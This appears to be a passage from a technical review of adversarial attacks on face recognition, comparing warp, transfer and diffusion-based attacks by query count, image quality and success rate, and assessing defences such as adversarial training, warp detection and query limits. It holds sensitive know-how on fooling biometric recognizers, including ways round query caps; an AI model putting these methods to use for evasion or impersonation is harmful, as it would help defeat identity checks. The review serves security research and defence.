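| 1 | 18,200 | 18,220 |
| 44 | 414 | 434 |
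| 1,141 | 16 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 22 |

Wang and colleagues do not report the number of queries per face. They list 1,141 test photographs for VGG16, one of their two recognizers, which works out to about 16 queries per photograph in the first stage. The table also includes a row for 44 faces because the published success rates suggest that the VGG16 test may have used only 44.

These averages include the faces on which the attack fails. Against ResNet50, the other recognizer, warps that moved a typical pixel by 0.4 pixels worked on 8% of the photographs. If all 1,159 test photographs were used, that is about 93 successes, or 196 first-stage queries per success. Warps of 2.7 pixels worked on 60%, which reduces the number of first-stage queries to 26 per success, but they alter the face much more.

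"A huge number of queries" is therefore a fair description for someone who wants to alter one photograph, but misleading for someone who wants to alter thousands. A noise attack that uses 5,000 queries per image would have used more than Amora by the fourth photograph, though the images would not be comparable.

Researchers also count queries differently. Kim describes submitting 100 face images as "a single non-adaptive query", because the attacker chooses all the images before seeing any answers. Amora's smiling pictures did not depend on earlier answers either, so the same convention would count its 18,200 queries as one. The convention is a reasonable way to describe how little the attacker has to interact with the system, but a service that charges per image would still charge for 18,200.

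These queries did not improve the images, however they are counted. Wang and colleagues made the same 18,200 submissions whether they then warped a face by a hundredth of a pixel or by almost three pixels. They controlled image quality by choosing the strength of the warp. To test the claimed trade-off, they would have had to repeat the attack with, say, 1,000, 5,000 and 18,200 pictures of smiling faces and check whether the larger collections produced gentler warps that still worked.

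### The missing comparison

Kasichainula and colleagues present their attack, RAF, as the way to avoid the trade-off. In the preprint's section on ablations (experiments that isolate the parts of a method), they announce a comparison with GFLM and Amora, but the main text gives no figures for it. They also published the paper at the 2022 IEEE Big Data conference, and that version is worth checking for the figures before citing the comparison.

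The preprint also gives inconsistent figures for the number of queries RAF needs, fewer than seven in one place and fewer than four in another. The difference matters in its hardest case, a limit of three queries per period, because an attack with at most three queries would fit into one period, while one with six would need two.

Kasichainula and colleagues did not measure image quality, so even a complete comparison of query counts would not have shown that RAF avoids the trade-off. If its faces look badly distorted, RAF is another attack that needs few queries but produces poor images.

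### Why the three studies don't fit on one curve

The experiments on GFLM, Amora and RAF differ too much for a plot of their image quality against number of queries to be meaningful.

| | GFLM | Amora | RAF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Full model | Confidence scores | Decisions and confidence scores |
| What counts as success | Any wrong name | Any wrong name, or confidence below 0.6 | Any wrong name, or no match, counted separately |
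| Recognizers | FaceNet classifier | Two VGG-Face classifiers | One commercial service, three open models |
| Queries to the target | None | 18,200 in advance, plus tries on each face | Fewer than 7 |
| Reported success | 99.96% | Up to 61% | Counts without clear totals |
| Measure of image quality | None | SSIM and cosine similarity | None |

Differences in what counts as success could alone change the size of the warp considerably. GFLM reduced the recognizer's confidence in the right name to an average of 1.2%. In Amora, Wang and colleagues counted any confidence below 60% as a success when they collected their smiles, and probably in the final test too. Starting from 98%, a fall to 60% is a drop of 3.5 in log-odds, and a fall to 1.2% is a drop of 8.3. If the log-odds fall in proportion to how far the features move, GFLM has to move them about 2.4 times as far as it would under Amora's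 rule. This would make GFLM's images look worse regardless of how good the attack is.

Match thresholds cause the same problem for systems that compare embeddings. The GFLM example with a similarity of 0.33 succeeds at one ArcFace threshold and fails at the other, even though both are meant to allow one false match in 1,000. The thresholds presumably come from different versions of ArcFace or were computed in different ways, so attackers in two studies may face different tasks even when the recognizer's name and the stated error rate are the same.

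SSIM is the only quality measure available for both GFLM and Amora, but it cannot show whether the claimed trade-off exists. Most of Amora's successes against VGG16 had an SSIM above 0.95, while GFLM averaged 0.82 and 0.55 in two later tests. These figures are not directly comparable, because the GFLM averages come from different photographs and were not limited to successful attacks. VGG16 would also probably have failed on many of the photographs counted as Amora's successes without any warp.

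### What remains of the claim

The studies support a trade-off between image quality and attack success. When Wang and colleagues strengthened their warps, ResNet50 failed more often, but the faces differed more from the originals. Deb and colleagues found the same pattern for noise in 2019. When they allowed their attack to make larger changes, it impersonated people more often and SSIM fell. Neither result involves the number of queries.

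Any one search method probably also has a trade-off between image quality and number of queries, as the noise attack by Dong and colleagues did. But there is no good reason to think a search for a warp would need a huge number of queries when the recognizer returns scores and the attacker adjusts only 20 or 136 numbers.

The claim is more defensible as a description of the literature in 2022. Neither of the attacks that Kasichainula and colleagues cite had shown that a black-box attacker with one photograph could get a natural-looking warped face from a few queries. They were right that no such attack had been demonstrated, but that isn't evidence that one is impossible, and RAF did not demonstrate one either.

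None of the three studies tested the case where the trade-off is most likely to be severe, in which an attacker sees only yes-or-no answers and wants to match one particular person. Such an attacker can't measure how small changes to the warp affect the match score, can't succeed by being misidentified as just anyone, and may find that no modest warp brings the photograph's embedding close enough to the victim's.

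## Can an attacker get natural images without queries to the target?

An attacker who would get only yes-or-no answers from the target can build the image on surrogate models and rely on transfer instead of searching against the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) defines a strict form of this attack, in which the attacker sends the target no queries while making the image.

The best recent attacks of this kind make a photograph match a chosen stranger more than 80% of the time in laboratory tests, and they redraw the face with an image generator instead of adding noise. The drawbacks are computing time and uncertainty, since the attacker can't tell from a surrogate whether the target will be fooled. The published scores also make it seem more certain than it is that the images look natural.

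### Why an image made for one recognizer fools another

Recognizers learn the same task from similar photographs, so they rely on some of the same features. A change that keeps a surrogate from detecting those features tends to have the same effect on the target.

Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the target's score. If the attacker makes a small change of length $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient, the target's score changes by about

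$$\Delta S \approx \epsilon\,\|g_t\|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is 0.1, the change has to be ten times as large as one computed from the target's own gradient. Transfer therefore tends to cost image quality.

Averaging several surrogates helps. Suppose that every model's gradient has length 1 and consists of a part common to all models and a part peculiar to that model, and that all these parts are at right angles to one another. If any two gradients have a cosine of $\rho$, the average over $K$ surrogates has a cosine with the target's gradient of

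$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/K}}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, this is 0.10 for one surrogate, 0.16 for three and 0.23 for ten, and it never exceeds 0.32. Real gradients don't follow the formula exactly, but it explains why a few extra surrogates help a lot and further ones add little.

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) examines what two models must share for transfer to work. It studies detectors that decide whether a face is fake, rather than whose it is. The researchers trained 60 detectors from six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. For each detector, they used two noise attacks to alter 2,000 fake images, then tested the altered images on all the other detectors.

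With AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, only 7% of the images fooled another detector on average. Success was 22 percentage points higher when the two detectors had the same network design. The second attack averages its gradients over slight rotations, shifts and changes of scale, and its images fooled another detector 20% of the time. For this attack, shared pretraining mattered most (21 points), followed by shared training data (19 points).

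Mamede and colleagues also counted how often at least one surrogate produced an image that worked. This happened 64% of the time, even without surrogates that shared the target's design or covered all its fake training images. But an attacker does not know which image will work. Most targets had 30 eligible surrogates, so two attacks would give 60 candidate images, and finding one that works could take up to 60 queries.

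### Many versions of one surrogate

Zhou, Yin and colleagues (2024) create varied surrogate models from one public recognizer in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, which appeared at CVPR in 2025. Their method, diverse parameters augmentation, trains two copies of the recognizer on a large collection of faces, one starting from the published weights and the other from random ones. It saves a snapshot about every five rounds of training, which over 35 rounds gives roughly 16 related but different surrogates.

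It then computes noise that works against all the surrogates at once. At each step it also disturbs their internal features in the direction that makes them harder to fool. Because the noise has to work against these more resistant models, it depends less on the quirks of any one network.

The table shows how often the resulting images matched a person chosen beforehand, at thresholds that allow one false match in 1,000. The surrogates all came from a small recognizer called MobileFace, and the photographs came from LFW. The last column gives the average for four recognizers hardened against noise.

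| Surrogates | IR152 | IRSE50 | FaceNet | Hardened models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MobileFace | 5.3% | 73.4% | 7.5% | 5.2% |
| Original and both final versions | 20.3% | 86.7% | 33.6% | 17.8% |
| All snapshots | 35.9% | 91.3% | 67.9% | 32.9% |
| All snapshots, features disturbed | 67.7% | 98.2% | 90.8% | 59.0% |

In the first row, the same images fooled one recognizer 73% of the time and another 5%, so an attacker can't be sure how well they will work on the target. Some of the gain in the second row may come from the new training photographs, but the rise from the second row to the third must come from the extra snapshots, because those two rows use the same two training runs.

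The choice of starting model still matters. Against IR152, the full method succeeded 74% of the time when it started from IRSE50 but 43% when it started from FaceNet. An attacker who never queries the target can't find out which starting model works better.

The method also needs much more computing. With 200 updates per image and about 16 surrogates, it computes about 3,200 network gradients per photograph, compared with 200 for a single surrogate. It must also train the two copies first. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review, notes that many recent attacks improve transfer but need more computing, and recommends that researchers report the overhead.

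Image quality did not improve. Zhou and colleagues describe their LPIPS distances as on par with those of earlier attacks. This is unsurprising, because all of these attacks are allowed to change each colour value by up to 10 brightness steps, which is probably enough to show on smooth skin.

### Letting a generator draw the change

An image generator is trained on real photographs, so most of its outputs look like photographs. An attacker who searches only these outputs can change many pixels by large amounts without producing visible noise. A generator can also redraw a jaw and its shading, whereas a warp moves the old shadows along with the skin.

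Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *ADV-TGD*, do this with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a public generator that works on a compressed code of the image. Their attack adds noise to the code of the original photograph and has the generator remove it. It blends the result with the original code so that only the face changes, then decodes it into a picture. Three surrogate recognizers compare that picture with a photograph of the victim. Their gradients adjust a small set of added weights in the generator, and the cycle repeats 65 times. The main term of the loss is

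$$L_{id} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max(0,\; \tau_k + \Delta - s_k)$$

where $s_k$ is the face's similarity to the victim according to surrogate $k$, $\tau_k$ is that surrogate's match threshold and $\Delta$ is a safety margin. With a threshold of 0.35 and a margin of 0.05, a surrogate that gives 0.25 contributes 0.15, while one that gives 0.45 contributes nothing. The search therefore concentrates on the surrogates that still reject the face. Another term penalizes similarity to the original person.

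Averaged over four target recognizers and two collections of portraits, the images matched the chosen victim 85.9% of the time. The success rate was 63.4% against FaceNet and 89% to 96% against the other three recognizers. The thresholds allowed one false match in 100, ten times the rate in the tests by Zhou and colleagues. Unmodified photographs already matched the victim 4.3% of the time on average, and 13.6% in one of the eight tests.

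The edits change both shape and texture. Ahmadieh and Karimian report that the search first alters the overall geometry of the face, then refines the jawline, eye shape and skin to match the victim. They do not measure how much of the success comes from moving features. They found mostly broad changes rather than fine noise in their frequency analysis, but this does not separate shape from texture, because a broad change could be a wider jaw or a different shadow on the cheek.

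### How good are the generated images?

The average SSIM was 0.981 and the PSNR 28.2 decibels. Blending raises both scores because it leaves the background almost untouched. More importantly, a face that takes on the victim's jaw, eyes and skin may start to look like the victim, and matching it to the victim would then be only a small error. Ahmadieh and Karimian evaluated the images with computed scores, which can't show whether people would see the victim in them.

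The reported Fréchet distance from real pictures, where lower is better, is 25.9 for Adv-TGD and 26.1 for DiffAM, an earlier make-up attack. But viewers in the study by Wei and colleagues found DiffAM's images the least natural, so Adv-TGD's similar score is poor evidence that its faces look real.

A test of different masks, which limit where the generator may edit, comes closest to measuring a trade-off. It used a subset of the portraits and one target, IR152:

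| Area the attack may change | Success | PSNR | SSIM | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels that most affect the surrogates | 77.5% | 28.8 | 0.984 | 85 |
| Whole image | 88.5% | 23.5 | 0.958 | 42 |
| Face outline from landmarks | 87.5% | 25.3 | 0.968 | 37 |
| Outline and sensitive pixels combined | 91.0% | 28.2 | 0.979 | 88 |

The combined mask was more successful than the plain outline and kept images closer to the original, but it took more than twice as long. Extra computing can therefore improve both transfer and closeness, much as a better search algorithm improves the image for the same number of queries. The first and last rows had similar computing times, and the one with higher success had slightly lower closeness.

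The generator matters even more for closeness. With the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, the combined mask gave 87.5% success but an SSIM of only 0.819. With FLUX.1, a newer generator, SSIM was 0.982 and PSNR 29.3, the highest of the three. Ahmadieh and Karimian say it also produced rougher skin and more pixel noise, which a viewer would probably notice but the scores again don't reflect.

A month later, in *DiffAttack*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) edited the whole image instead of using a mask. The attack succeeded 84.9% of the time on average, with an SSIM of 0.961 and a PSNR of 24.5. They argue that masks leave unnatural halos around the face, but in *ADV-TGD* they say that editing the whole image severely distorts the background. The two papers also give different PSNR values for three of the five competing attacks, such as 28.2 and 30.0 for Adv-CPG, so small differences in these scores mean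 little.

### A patch with a few dozen queries

*SAP-DIFF* also uses a diffusion model, but it generates a patch that covers part of the face like a mask. The patch follows the curves of the face without moving any features, so the attack changes texture, not geometry. It matched a chosen person in 93% to 98% of attempts, with an average of 33 queries on LFW and 37 on a collection of celebrity portraits. The paper measures success and queries but not image quality.

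The query count is also doubtful. The attack needs the target's full embeddings, which few services return. The published algorithm takes the gradient of a loss that includes the target's embedding of the altered face. An attacker who receives only the embedding can't compute that gradient, and estimating it would take extra queries. The 33 queries are therefore closer to 33 white-box updates than to 33 submissions to an ordinary service.

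The paper's transfer tests are more informative about real systems. They covered three commercial services. Patches made against FaceNet alone fooled Face++ in 3.5% of attempts, iFLYTEK in 6% and Aliyun in none. With three surrogates, the rates rose to 75.5% for Face++ and 19.5% for iFLYTEK, but only 5.5% for Aliyun. The large gain on Face++ may mean that its model resembles the surrogates, as the paper suggests.

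### When the target crops the face differently

A surrogate can use the same recognizer as the target but preprocess images differently. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) isolated this problem by using the same ArcFace model for both surrogate and target and changing only the face detector or the resizing method. They tested three noise attacks for dodging on 3,000 portraits, with seven detectors and four resizing methods.

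When the attacker and the target used the same detector, nearly every image succeeded. When they used different detectors, success fell to as little as 22%, because each detector draws its box differently, so the noise no longer lands where the attacker planned. In one pairing, the altered photograph's average similarity to the original rose from −0.58 to 0.56. The resizing method hardly mattered, except that one attack failed almost completely when the attacker computed it with nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies single pixels instead of blending them.

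To recover some of the loss, Croft and colleagues computed each update from nine versions of the picture, five cropped by different detectors and four resized at random. The table shows attacks designed around one detector, MTCNN, when the target used either MTCNN or another called OpenCV:

| Attack | Target uses MTCNN | Target uses OpenCV | OpenCV, after varied crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowKey | 100% | 66% | 90% |
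| MIM | 100% | 69% | 89% |
| TIP-IM | 99% | 84% | 90% |

The varied crops recovered much of the lost success but required roughly nine times as many network gradients per update. Croft and colleagues say that the noise did not become more visible, and give an average PSNR of 12.5 decibels before and after. That figure cannot be right on the usual scale, since their limits of 8 and 12 brightness steps guarantee at least 30 and 26 decibels.

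The thresholds in this study accepted one stranger in 20, so a dodging image had to end up far from the original to count as a success. At a stricter threshold, dodging would work more often after a change of detector. Impersonation would be harder, and the attacker would usually know neither the recognizer nor the detector.

Croft and colleagues did not test warps or different alignment methods. A warp might be less affected by a new crop, because cropping does not change where the nose sits relative to the eyes.

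### A different trade-off

Transfer attacks avoid the choice between poor images and a huge number of queries, if their images are as natural as their developers believe. Adv-TGD takes 88 seconds on a fast graphics card, while 10,000 queries at one a second take nearly three hours. Failed attempts also add few queries. If attempts succeeded independently, an attacker would need fewer than two submissions on average at a success rate of 63%, and about 18 at 5.5%. In practice, a target that rejects one image will often reject the next for the same reason, and the attacker may never succeed.

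An attacker who does not query the target has to balance naturalness, transfer and computing time. Larger edits transfer better but change the face more, while better surrogates or masks improve the balance but require more computing. The attacker need not repeat this computing for every image. In what Kilany and Mahfouz call a semi-white-box attack, the attacker trains a generator once against a surrogate and then uses it on any number of photographs.

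AdvFaces, which Deb and colleagues introduced in 2019, works this way and takes 0.01 seconds per image. The AdvFaces paper also has the only direct comparison between a generative transfer attack and a pure warp, GFLM. On the same LFW photographs, with the same recognizers and thresholds, AdvFaces made ArcFace reject the right person in 64.5% of comparisons, while GFLM did so in 3.4%. Against the two commercial matchers, AdvFaces reached 83% and 61%, while GFLM stayed below 10% on both. AdvFaces images also had a higher SSIM, at 0.95.

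Deb and colleagues trained AdvFaces to push embeddings apart but computed the warps against a classifier, which is the most important difference between the conditions. AdvFaces also adds a mask of pixel changes without moving facial features, so its advantage does not show that generated changes of shape transfer better than warps. The attacks that Ahmadieh and Karimian compare with Adv-TGD and DiffAttack use noise, make-up or generated edits, and none is a pure warp. Amora's high transfer rates are too hard to reconcile with its other results to provide the missing evidence on warps. How well a warp would transfer if the attacker optimized it against several modern recognizers remains unknown.

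## Which defences work against warped faces?

Researchers have not shown that any defence reliably stops warped faces, and they have tested few defences on warps. Training a recognizer on noisy images cut the success of the landmark attacks FLM and GFLM by a third to a half. A detector caught most faces altered with one Photoshop tool, but its accuracy fell sharply once the pictures had passed through Facebook. Blurring and compression probably do little against a smooth warp, and query limits hinder only attackers who need many queries.

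### Training on noise

Adversarial training adds altered images, labelled with the right names, to a recognizer's training data. Kilany and Mahfouz call it the most popular defence. It looks for the model weights $\psi$ that solve

$$\min_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{e \in \mathcal{S}} L(\psi;\, x+e,\, y)\right]$$

where $x$ is a photograph, $y$ the right name, $L$ the training loss and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of changes that the training covers. The inner part is an attack, and the outer part adjusts the recognizer until the attack does as little harm as possible. For noise, $\mathcal{S}$ usually contains every change that alters no pixel value by more than a fixed limit.

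Dabouei and colleagues attacked recognizers that had gone through three versions of this training. One version used FGSM, the single-step fast gradient sign method, and another used PGD, which repeats such steps. Ensemble training added noise computed on other models. The table shows how often each attack succeeded:

| Training | FGSM noise | stAdv | FLM | GFLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | not given | 99.2% | 99.9% | 99.96% |
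| FGSM | 19.1% | 37.0% | 54.8% | 62.0% |
| Ensemble | 16.3% | 33.8% | 53.6% | 61.8% |
| PGD | 19.0% | 39.2% | 55.7% | 67.4% |

Training on noise evidently gave some protection against warps. A warp affects the recognizer only through the pixels it changes, so for a displacement $f$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'} \cdot \frac{\partial x'}{\partial f}$$

If training makes the loss less sensitive to pixel values, the first factor shrinks and each small movement does less damage.

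The protection is incomplete because warps go far outside $\mathcal{S}$. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel can change a pixel's brightness by 0.6, while a typical noise limit of 8 brightness steps is about 0.03, so the recognizer has never trained on such large changes. It can also learn to ignore faint noise completely, since noise carries no information about identity, but it can't ignore shape because people's faces differ in shape.

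The table probably exaggerates the gap between noise and warps, because FGSM takes a single step while FLM and GFLM take several. Noise from PGD, which also takes several steps, would have been a fairer comparison. Dabouei and colleagues attribute GFLM's lead over FLM to its more natural faces, but the reason may be that GFLM moved the features further. They do not report how well the hardened recognizers handled ordinary photographs.

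### Training on edited faces

StyleAT, a defence by Shapira and colleagues, trains a recognizer on faces that an image generator has altered. The altered faces come from an attack called BoundStyle. It first finds the list of numbers $l$ from which the generator, StyleGAN3, rebuilds the photograph almost exactly. It then looks for a change $\delta$ to that list that minimizes

$$\cos\big(F(G(l+\delta)),\; F(x_e)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_2 \le \beta$$

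Here $G$ is the generator, $F$ aligns a face and computes its embedding, and $x_e$ is the enrolled photograph of the same person. The search starts from a random $\delta$ and follows the gradient. Whenever $\delta$ becomes longer than $\beta$, the program scales it back to length $\beta$.

The full BoundStyle attack takes 30 steps, or about 8 seconds per image. DiffPrivate, an earlier attack that edits faces with a diffusion model, takes 79 seconds. StyleAT uses only three steps of BoundStyle during training, which are enough to produce most of the attack's effect. At $\beta = 3$, an undefended recognizer accepted 51% of genuine pairs after three steps and 40% after 30.

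The training loss has three parts:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{clean} + \lambda_2 L_{edit} + \lambda_3 L_{noise}$$

Each part compares a photograph $a$ with another photograph $p$ of the same person and with $n$, the most similar photograph of anyone else in the batch:

$$\max\big(0,\; s(n,a) - s(p,a) + \mu\big)$$

where $s$ is the similarity. This is zero once the same-person similarity exceeds the other by the margin $\mu$. In $L_{clean}$ the photograph $a$ is unaltered, and in $L_{edit}$ BoundStyle has edited it. In $L_{noise}$ the edited version also carries noise of up to 24 brightness steps. For a ResNet recognizer, the weights were 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. Each training run took four days on eight graphics cards.

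Shapira and colleagues altered one photograph in each of 372 genuine pairs and measured how many pairs the recognizer still accepted. The threshold allowed one false match in 100. The table gives results for the 216 pairs from LFW, with attackers who could read the defended model:

| Attack | ResNet | ResNet with StyleAT | RepVGG | RepVGG with StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
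| BoundStyle, $\beta = 1$ | 93.5% | 97.7% | 92.6% | 97.2% |
| BoundStyle, $\beta = 2$ | 70.8% | 84.3% | 69.4% | 84.7% |
| BoundStyle, $\beta = 3$ | 39.5% | 50.7% | 40.5% | 54.3% |
| DiffPrivate, strength 4 | 71.8% | 86.6% | 72.7% | 92.6% |
| DiffPrivate, strength 6 | 33.8% | 47.2% | 38.0% | 50.0% |

The paper's introduction gives gains of up to 28.6 percentage points against BoundStyle and 46.3 against DiffPrivate, but the largest gains in the results section are 33.3 and 50.9 points. Those were against attackers who computed their edits on the undefended recognizer and knew nothing of StyleAT. Against attackers who could read the defended model, the largest gain was 20.9 points. Gains were smaller on the other 156 pairs, from VGG-Face, where the confidence intervals with and without StyleAT overlapped at every strength.

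It is also debatable whether a recognizer should accept all of these faces. At $\beta = 2$, people recognized the person in only 48% of altered pairs from the two collections, while the defended ResNet accepted 84% of those from LFW. Shapira and colleagues tested only dodging, so their results don't show whether a defended recognizer would more easily accept an edited photograph of a stranger.

### Hidden noise in DiffPrivate

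StyleAT was not trained on DiffPrivate images, and Shapira and colleagues take its gains against them as evidence that the defence generalizes to unfamiliar edits. But their own tests suggest that DiffPrivate relies partly on fine, hidden noise that simple filters can remove. Filters such as JPEG compression can't reverse visible edits like aging, yet they raised acceptance by up to 31.5 points against DiffPrivate, compared with at most 6 against BoundStyle.

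The training results are consistent with this. Against DiffPrivate at strength 6, the undefended ResNet accepted 33.8% of pairs. Training with StyleAT raised this to 38.0% without the noise part of its loss and to 47.2% with it, so about two thirds of the gain came from training on noise. Against BoundStyle, the noise part changed acceptance by only about one percentage point in either direction.

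DOA, an older defence that trains on faces with adversarial patches, also shows that protection can carry over poorly. It raised ResNet's acceptance by 12.9 points against DiffPrivate at one strength, but lowered RepVGG's by 6 points against BoundStyle at another.

Shapira and colleagues did not test StyleAT on pure warps. It could plausibly give some protection against them, because the main directions of BoundStyle's edits include changes to nose shape and face width. But those directions also include ageing, lighting and pose, and the generator redraws the shading to match.

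Training directly on landmark warps would be a more obvious defence, and it should be computationally practical. One update of FLM took about 0.05 seconds on an older graphics card, compared with roughly 0.3 seconds for one step of BoundStyle. Neither Dabouei and colleagues nor Shapira and colleagues tried this defence.

### Training for alignment errors

Ebrahimi Saadabadi and colleagues trained a recognizer on geometric changes, but only shifts, rotations and changes of scale. For each training photograph, their method, ARoFace, uses gradients to find the combination of these changes that the recognizer handles worst, within a limit on how far the five alignment landmarks move.

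The test used deliberately misaligned photographs from IJB-B, a collection of mixed quality, and a threshold that allows one false match in 100,000. After this training, an ArcFace model accepted 61% of genuine pairs, up from 46%. With AdaFace, a method designed for poor images, acceptance rose from 16% to 49%. Performance on correctly aligned photographs barely changed. Training with random misalignments instead made the recognizer much worse on IJB-B.

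ARoFace offers little direct protection against warps, because Ebrahimi Saadabadi and colleagues deliberately chose changes that do not deform the face, and ordinary alignment already cancels those changes in a clear photograph. The training could help with a side effect of warping, since moving the nose also shifts the rest of the aligned crop slightly. It is mainly useful here as a model for training on landmark warps, because it suggests that which geometric changes are used matters more than simply including some. Landmark warps would be harder to train on, though, because a reshaped face may no longer look like the same person.

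### Can preprocessing remove a warp?

Another approach cleans the image before recognition and leaves the recognizer unchanged. Kilany and Mahfouz distinguish filters that treat every image from purification, which treats only images that a detector has flagged. Purification avoids damaging genuine photographs and causing false rejections.

Kasichainula and colleagues write that preprocessing cannot remove the threat from their attack, RAF, but they did not test this. They are probably right for ordinary filters and sizeable warps. A blur replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, and averaging 25 pixels reduces independent noise of 8 brightness steps to $8/\sqrt{25} = 1.6$ steps. But if a warp has moved the side of the nose from column 60 to column 63, a symmetrical blur softens the edge and leaves its midpoint at column 63. Compression mostly discards fine detail, so it also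 leaves the nose where the attacker put it. Shrinking the picture reduces the displacement and the distance between the eyes by the same factor.

The statement is less convincing for warps that depend on tiny movements. STBA, the attack on object classifiers, moves only the fine detail that a 3 by 3 blur removes, so a similar blur should undo much of the warp. An attack that stops as soon as the recognizer fails may also leave the score just below the match threshold. A slight blur could then raise the score above the threshold without moving the nose back to its original place.

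The closest experimental evidence comes from Shapira and colleagues, whose filters did little against BoundStyle. They also tested DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to try to remove both the noise and the attack. DiffPure raised acceptance by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6 points against BoundStyle. Perhaps a smoothly edited face resembles the diffusion model's training photographs, so the model keeps the edit but loses some identity detail when it rebuilds the image. Shapira and colleagues add that DiffPure had helped against spatial attacks in earlier work, which is evidence against the claim that no preprocessing can work.

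Alignment is a form of preprocessing that already removes part of a warp, and a system could take it further by stretching every face until all 68 landmarks match a standard template. This would cancel FLM and GFLM almost completely, provided that the system located the moved landmarks correctly. It would also give everyone the same face shape and leave the recognizer with little but texture. Experiments would be needed to measure how much this reduces accuracy.

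### Detecting a warp

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Photoshopped Faces by Scripting Photoshop*, built what they describe as the first detector for warped faces. They scripted Photoshop's Face-Aware Liquify tool, which has 16 settings for features such as nose width and chin height. They used random settings to make six warped versions of each photograph, about a million in all, and trained a network to tell warped faces from untouched ones.

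People found it very difficult to tell warped faces from originals. Forty participants practised on 15 pairs and then judged 35 more, each showing an original and a warped version side by side for six seconds. They picked the warped one 53.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The best version of the detector picked it in almost every pair. When a professional artist edited the faces to make people more attractive or change their expressions, participants were right 71.1% of the time and the detector 98.0%.

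A passport office or website usually has no original for comparison. On single images, the detector was right 97.1% of the time for random warps and 90.0% for the artist's warps. In the artist test, it missed 16% of the warped faces and wrongly flagged 4% of the originals. That false-alarm rate would be a serious problem where warps are rare. If 100 of every 100,000 submitted photographs were warped, the detector would catch 84 of them and flag about 4,000 genuine photographs, so only one flag in 49 would be correct.

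Accuracy also depended on what happened to the picture afterwards. The table shows how often three versions of the detector were right about single images in the artist test, before and after an upload to Facebook, which compresses pictures:

| Detector | Before upload | After upload |
|---|---|---|
| High resolution, trained on varied processing | 90% | 55% |
| Low resolution | 89% | 57% |
| Low resolution, trained on varied processing | 83% | 67% |

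The low-resolution version trained on varied processing was the least accurate before the images were processed and the most accurate afterwards. Printing and rescanning lowered its accuracy on random warps from 94% to 69%, and a strong blur lowered it to chance. These results suggest that the detector relies heavily on fine traces of resampling. A recognizer's crop of 112 by 112 pixels would keep few of these traces, so a service should run the detector on the full uploaded image before cropping it.

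The detector's accuracy also depended on the editing tool, falling from 90% to 64% when the artist used Photoshop's general Liquify brush instead. Wang and colleagues did not test warps built to fool a recognizer. FLM and GFLM also move landmarks, so the detector might catch some of their warps, but it would probably need examples of them in its training data. A network trained on face swaps did no better than chance on the Photoshop warps, so a service can't assume that a deepfake detector will catch warped faces.

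### Undoing the warp

Wang and colleagues trained a second network to estimate how far each pixel had moved, then used the estimate to move the pixels back. On edits the artist made with the face tool, this raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, measured against the original image, by 2.2 decibels, which cuts the mean squared error by about 40%. On edits with the general brush, it lowered the ratio by 0.7 decibels, so the restored face was further from the original than the warped one.

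Restoring a warped face is difficult because many different originals could have produced it. A wide nose may be the result of an edit, or the person may have a wide nose. Wang and colleagues did not run a face recognizer on the restored images. Even a partial correction could bring a similarity score back over the match threshold, but a wrong correction to an untouched photograph could push its score below it.

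### False alarms from beauty filters

People also warp their own photographs for harmless reasons. Apps such as Facetune slim jaws and change expressions much as an attack does, and detecting the change doesn't reveal why someone made it. Shapira and colleagues warn that rejecting every edited face would burden legitimate users, and note that even a perfect detector would not identify the person in the photograph.

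In *Deceptive Beauty*, Concas, La Cava and colleagues (2025) trained two standard networks to detect morphs of two people, then applied a skin-smoothing filter to the test images. Without the filter, the networks wrongly flagged 25% and 18% of genuine faces. With the mildest smoothing they flagged 70% and 90%, and with the strongest 80% and 100%. The rates with smoothing are all multiples of ten, so the test may have included only a few genuine faces. The networks were also weak detectors even without the filter, and the filter did not move any facial features. The experiment therefore shows that harmless retouching can greatly increase a morph detector's false alarms, but not how often a warp detector would raise them.

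Concas and colleagues call the flags on smoothed faces "expected and desirable", since a filter is a manipulation. That is reasonable for passport photographs, where an office can reject a retouched picture and ask for another, but less so for profile pictures on social media. Detection is also easier to use at registration than at a door. Dabouei and colleagues note that a system checking photographs for later use has plenty of time, while an access-control camera has to decide quickly.

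### Limiting and monitoring queries

A service can also make it harder to search for a warp. The simplest method is a cap on submissions. The table shows how long different attacks would take under a limit of three a day, similar to the one that Kasichainula and colleagues assumed in their hardest test:

| Attack | Submissions | Time at three a day |
|---|---|---|
| Finished image from a surrogate | 1 | 1 day |
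| RAF | up to 6 | 2 days |
| Landmark search with scores (estimate) | 380 | 4 months |
| Noise search with hard labels | 5,000 | 4.6 years |
| Amora's collection of smiles | 18,200 | 16.6 years |

Such a cap would stop the long searches but hardly delay RAF. An attacker with several accounts can also divide the submissions among them, so how well the cap works depends on how well the service controls new accounts.

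Without the similarity scores, an attacker can't calculate the slopes needed to choose a direction. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, say that a service can easily defend against score-based attacks by shortening the scores or adding noise to them. This is too optimistic for warps, because a search over 136 landmark coordinates is small enough that yes-or-no answers could still guide it, and RAF needs to know only whether the recognizer returned the right name.

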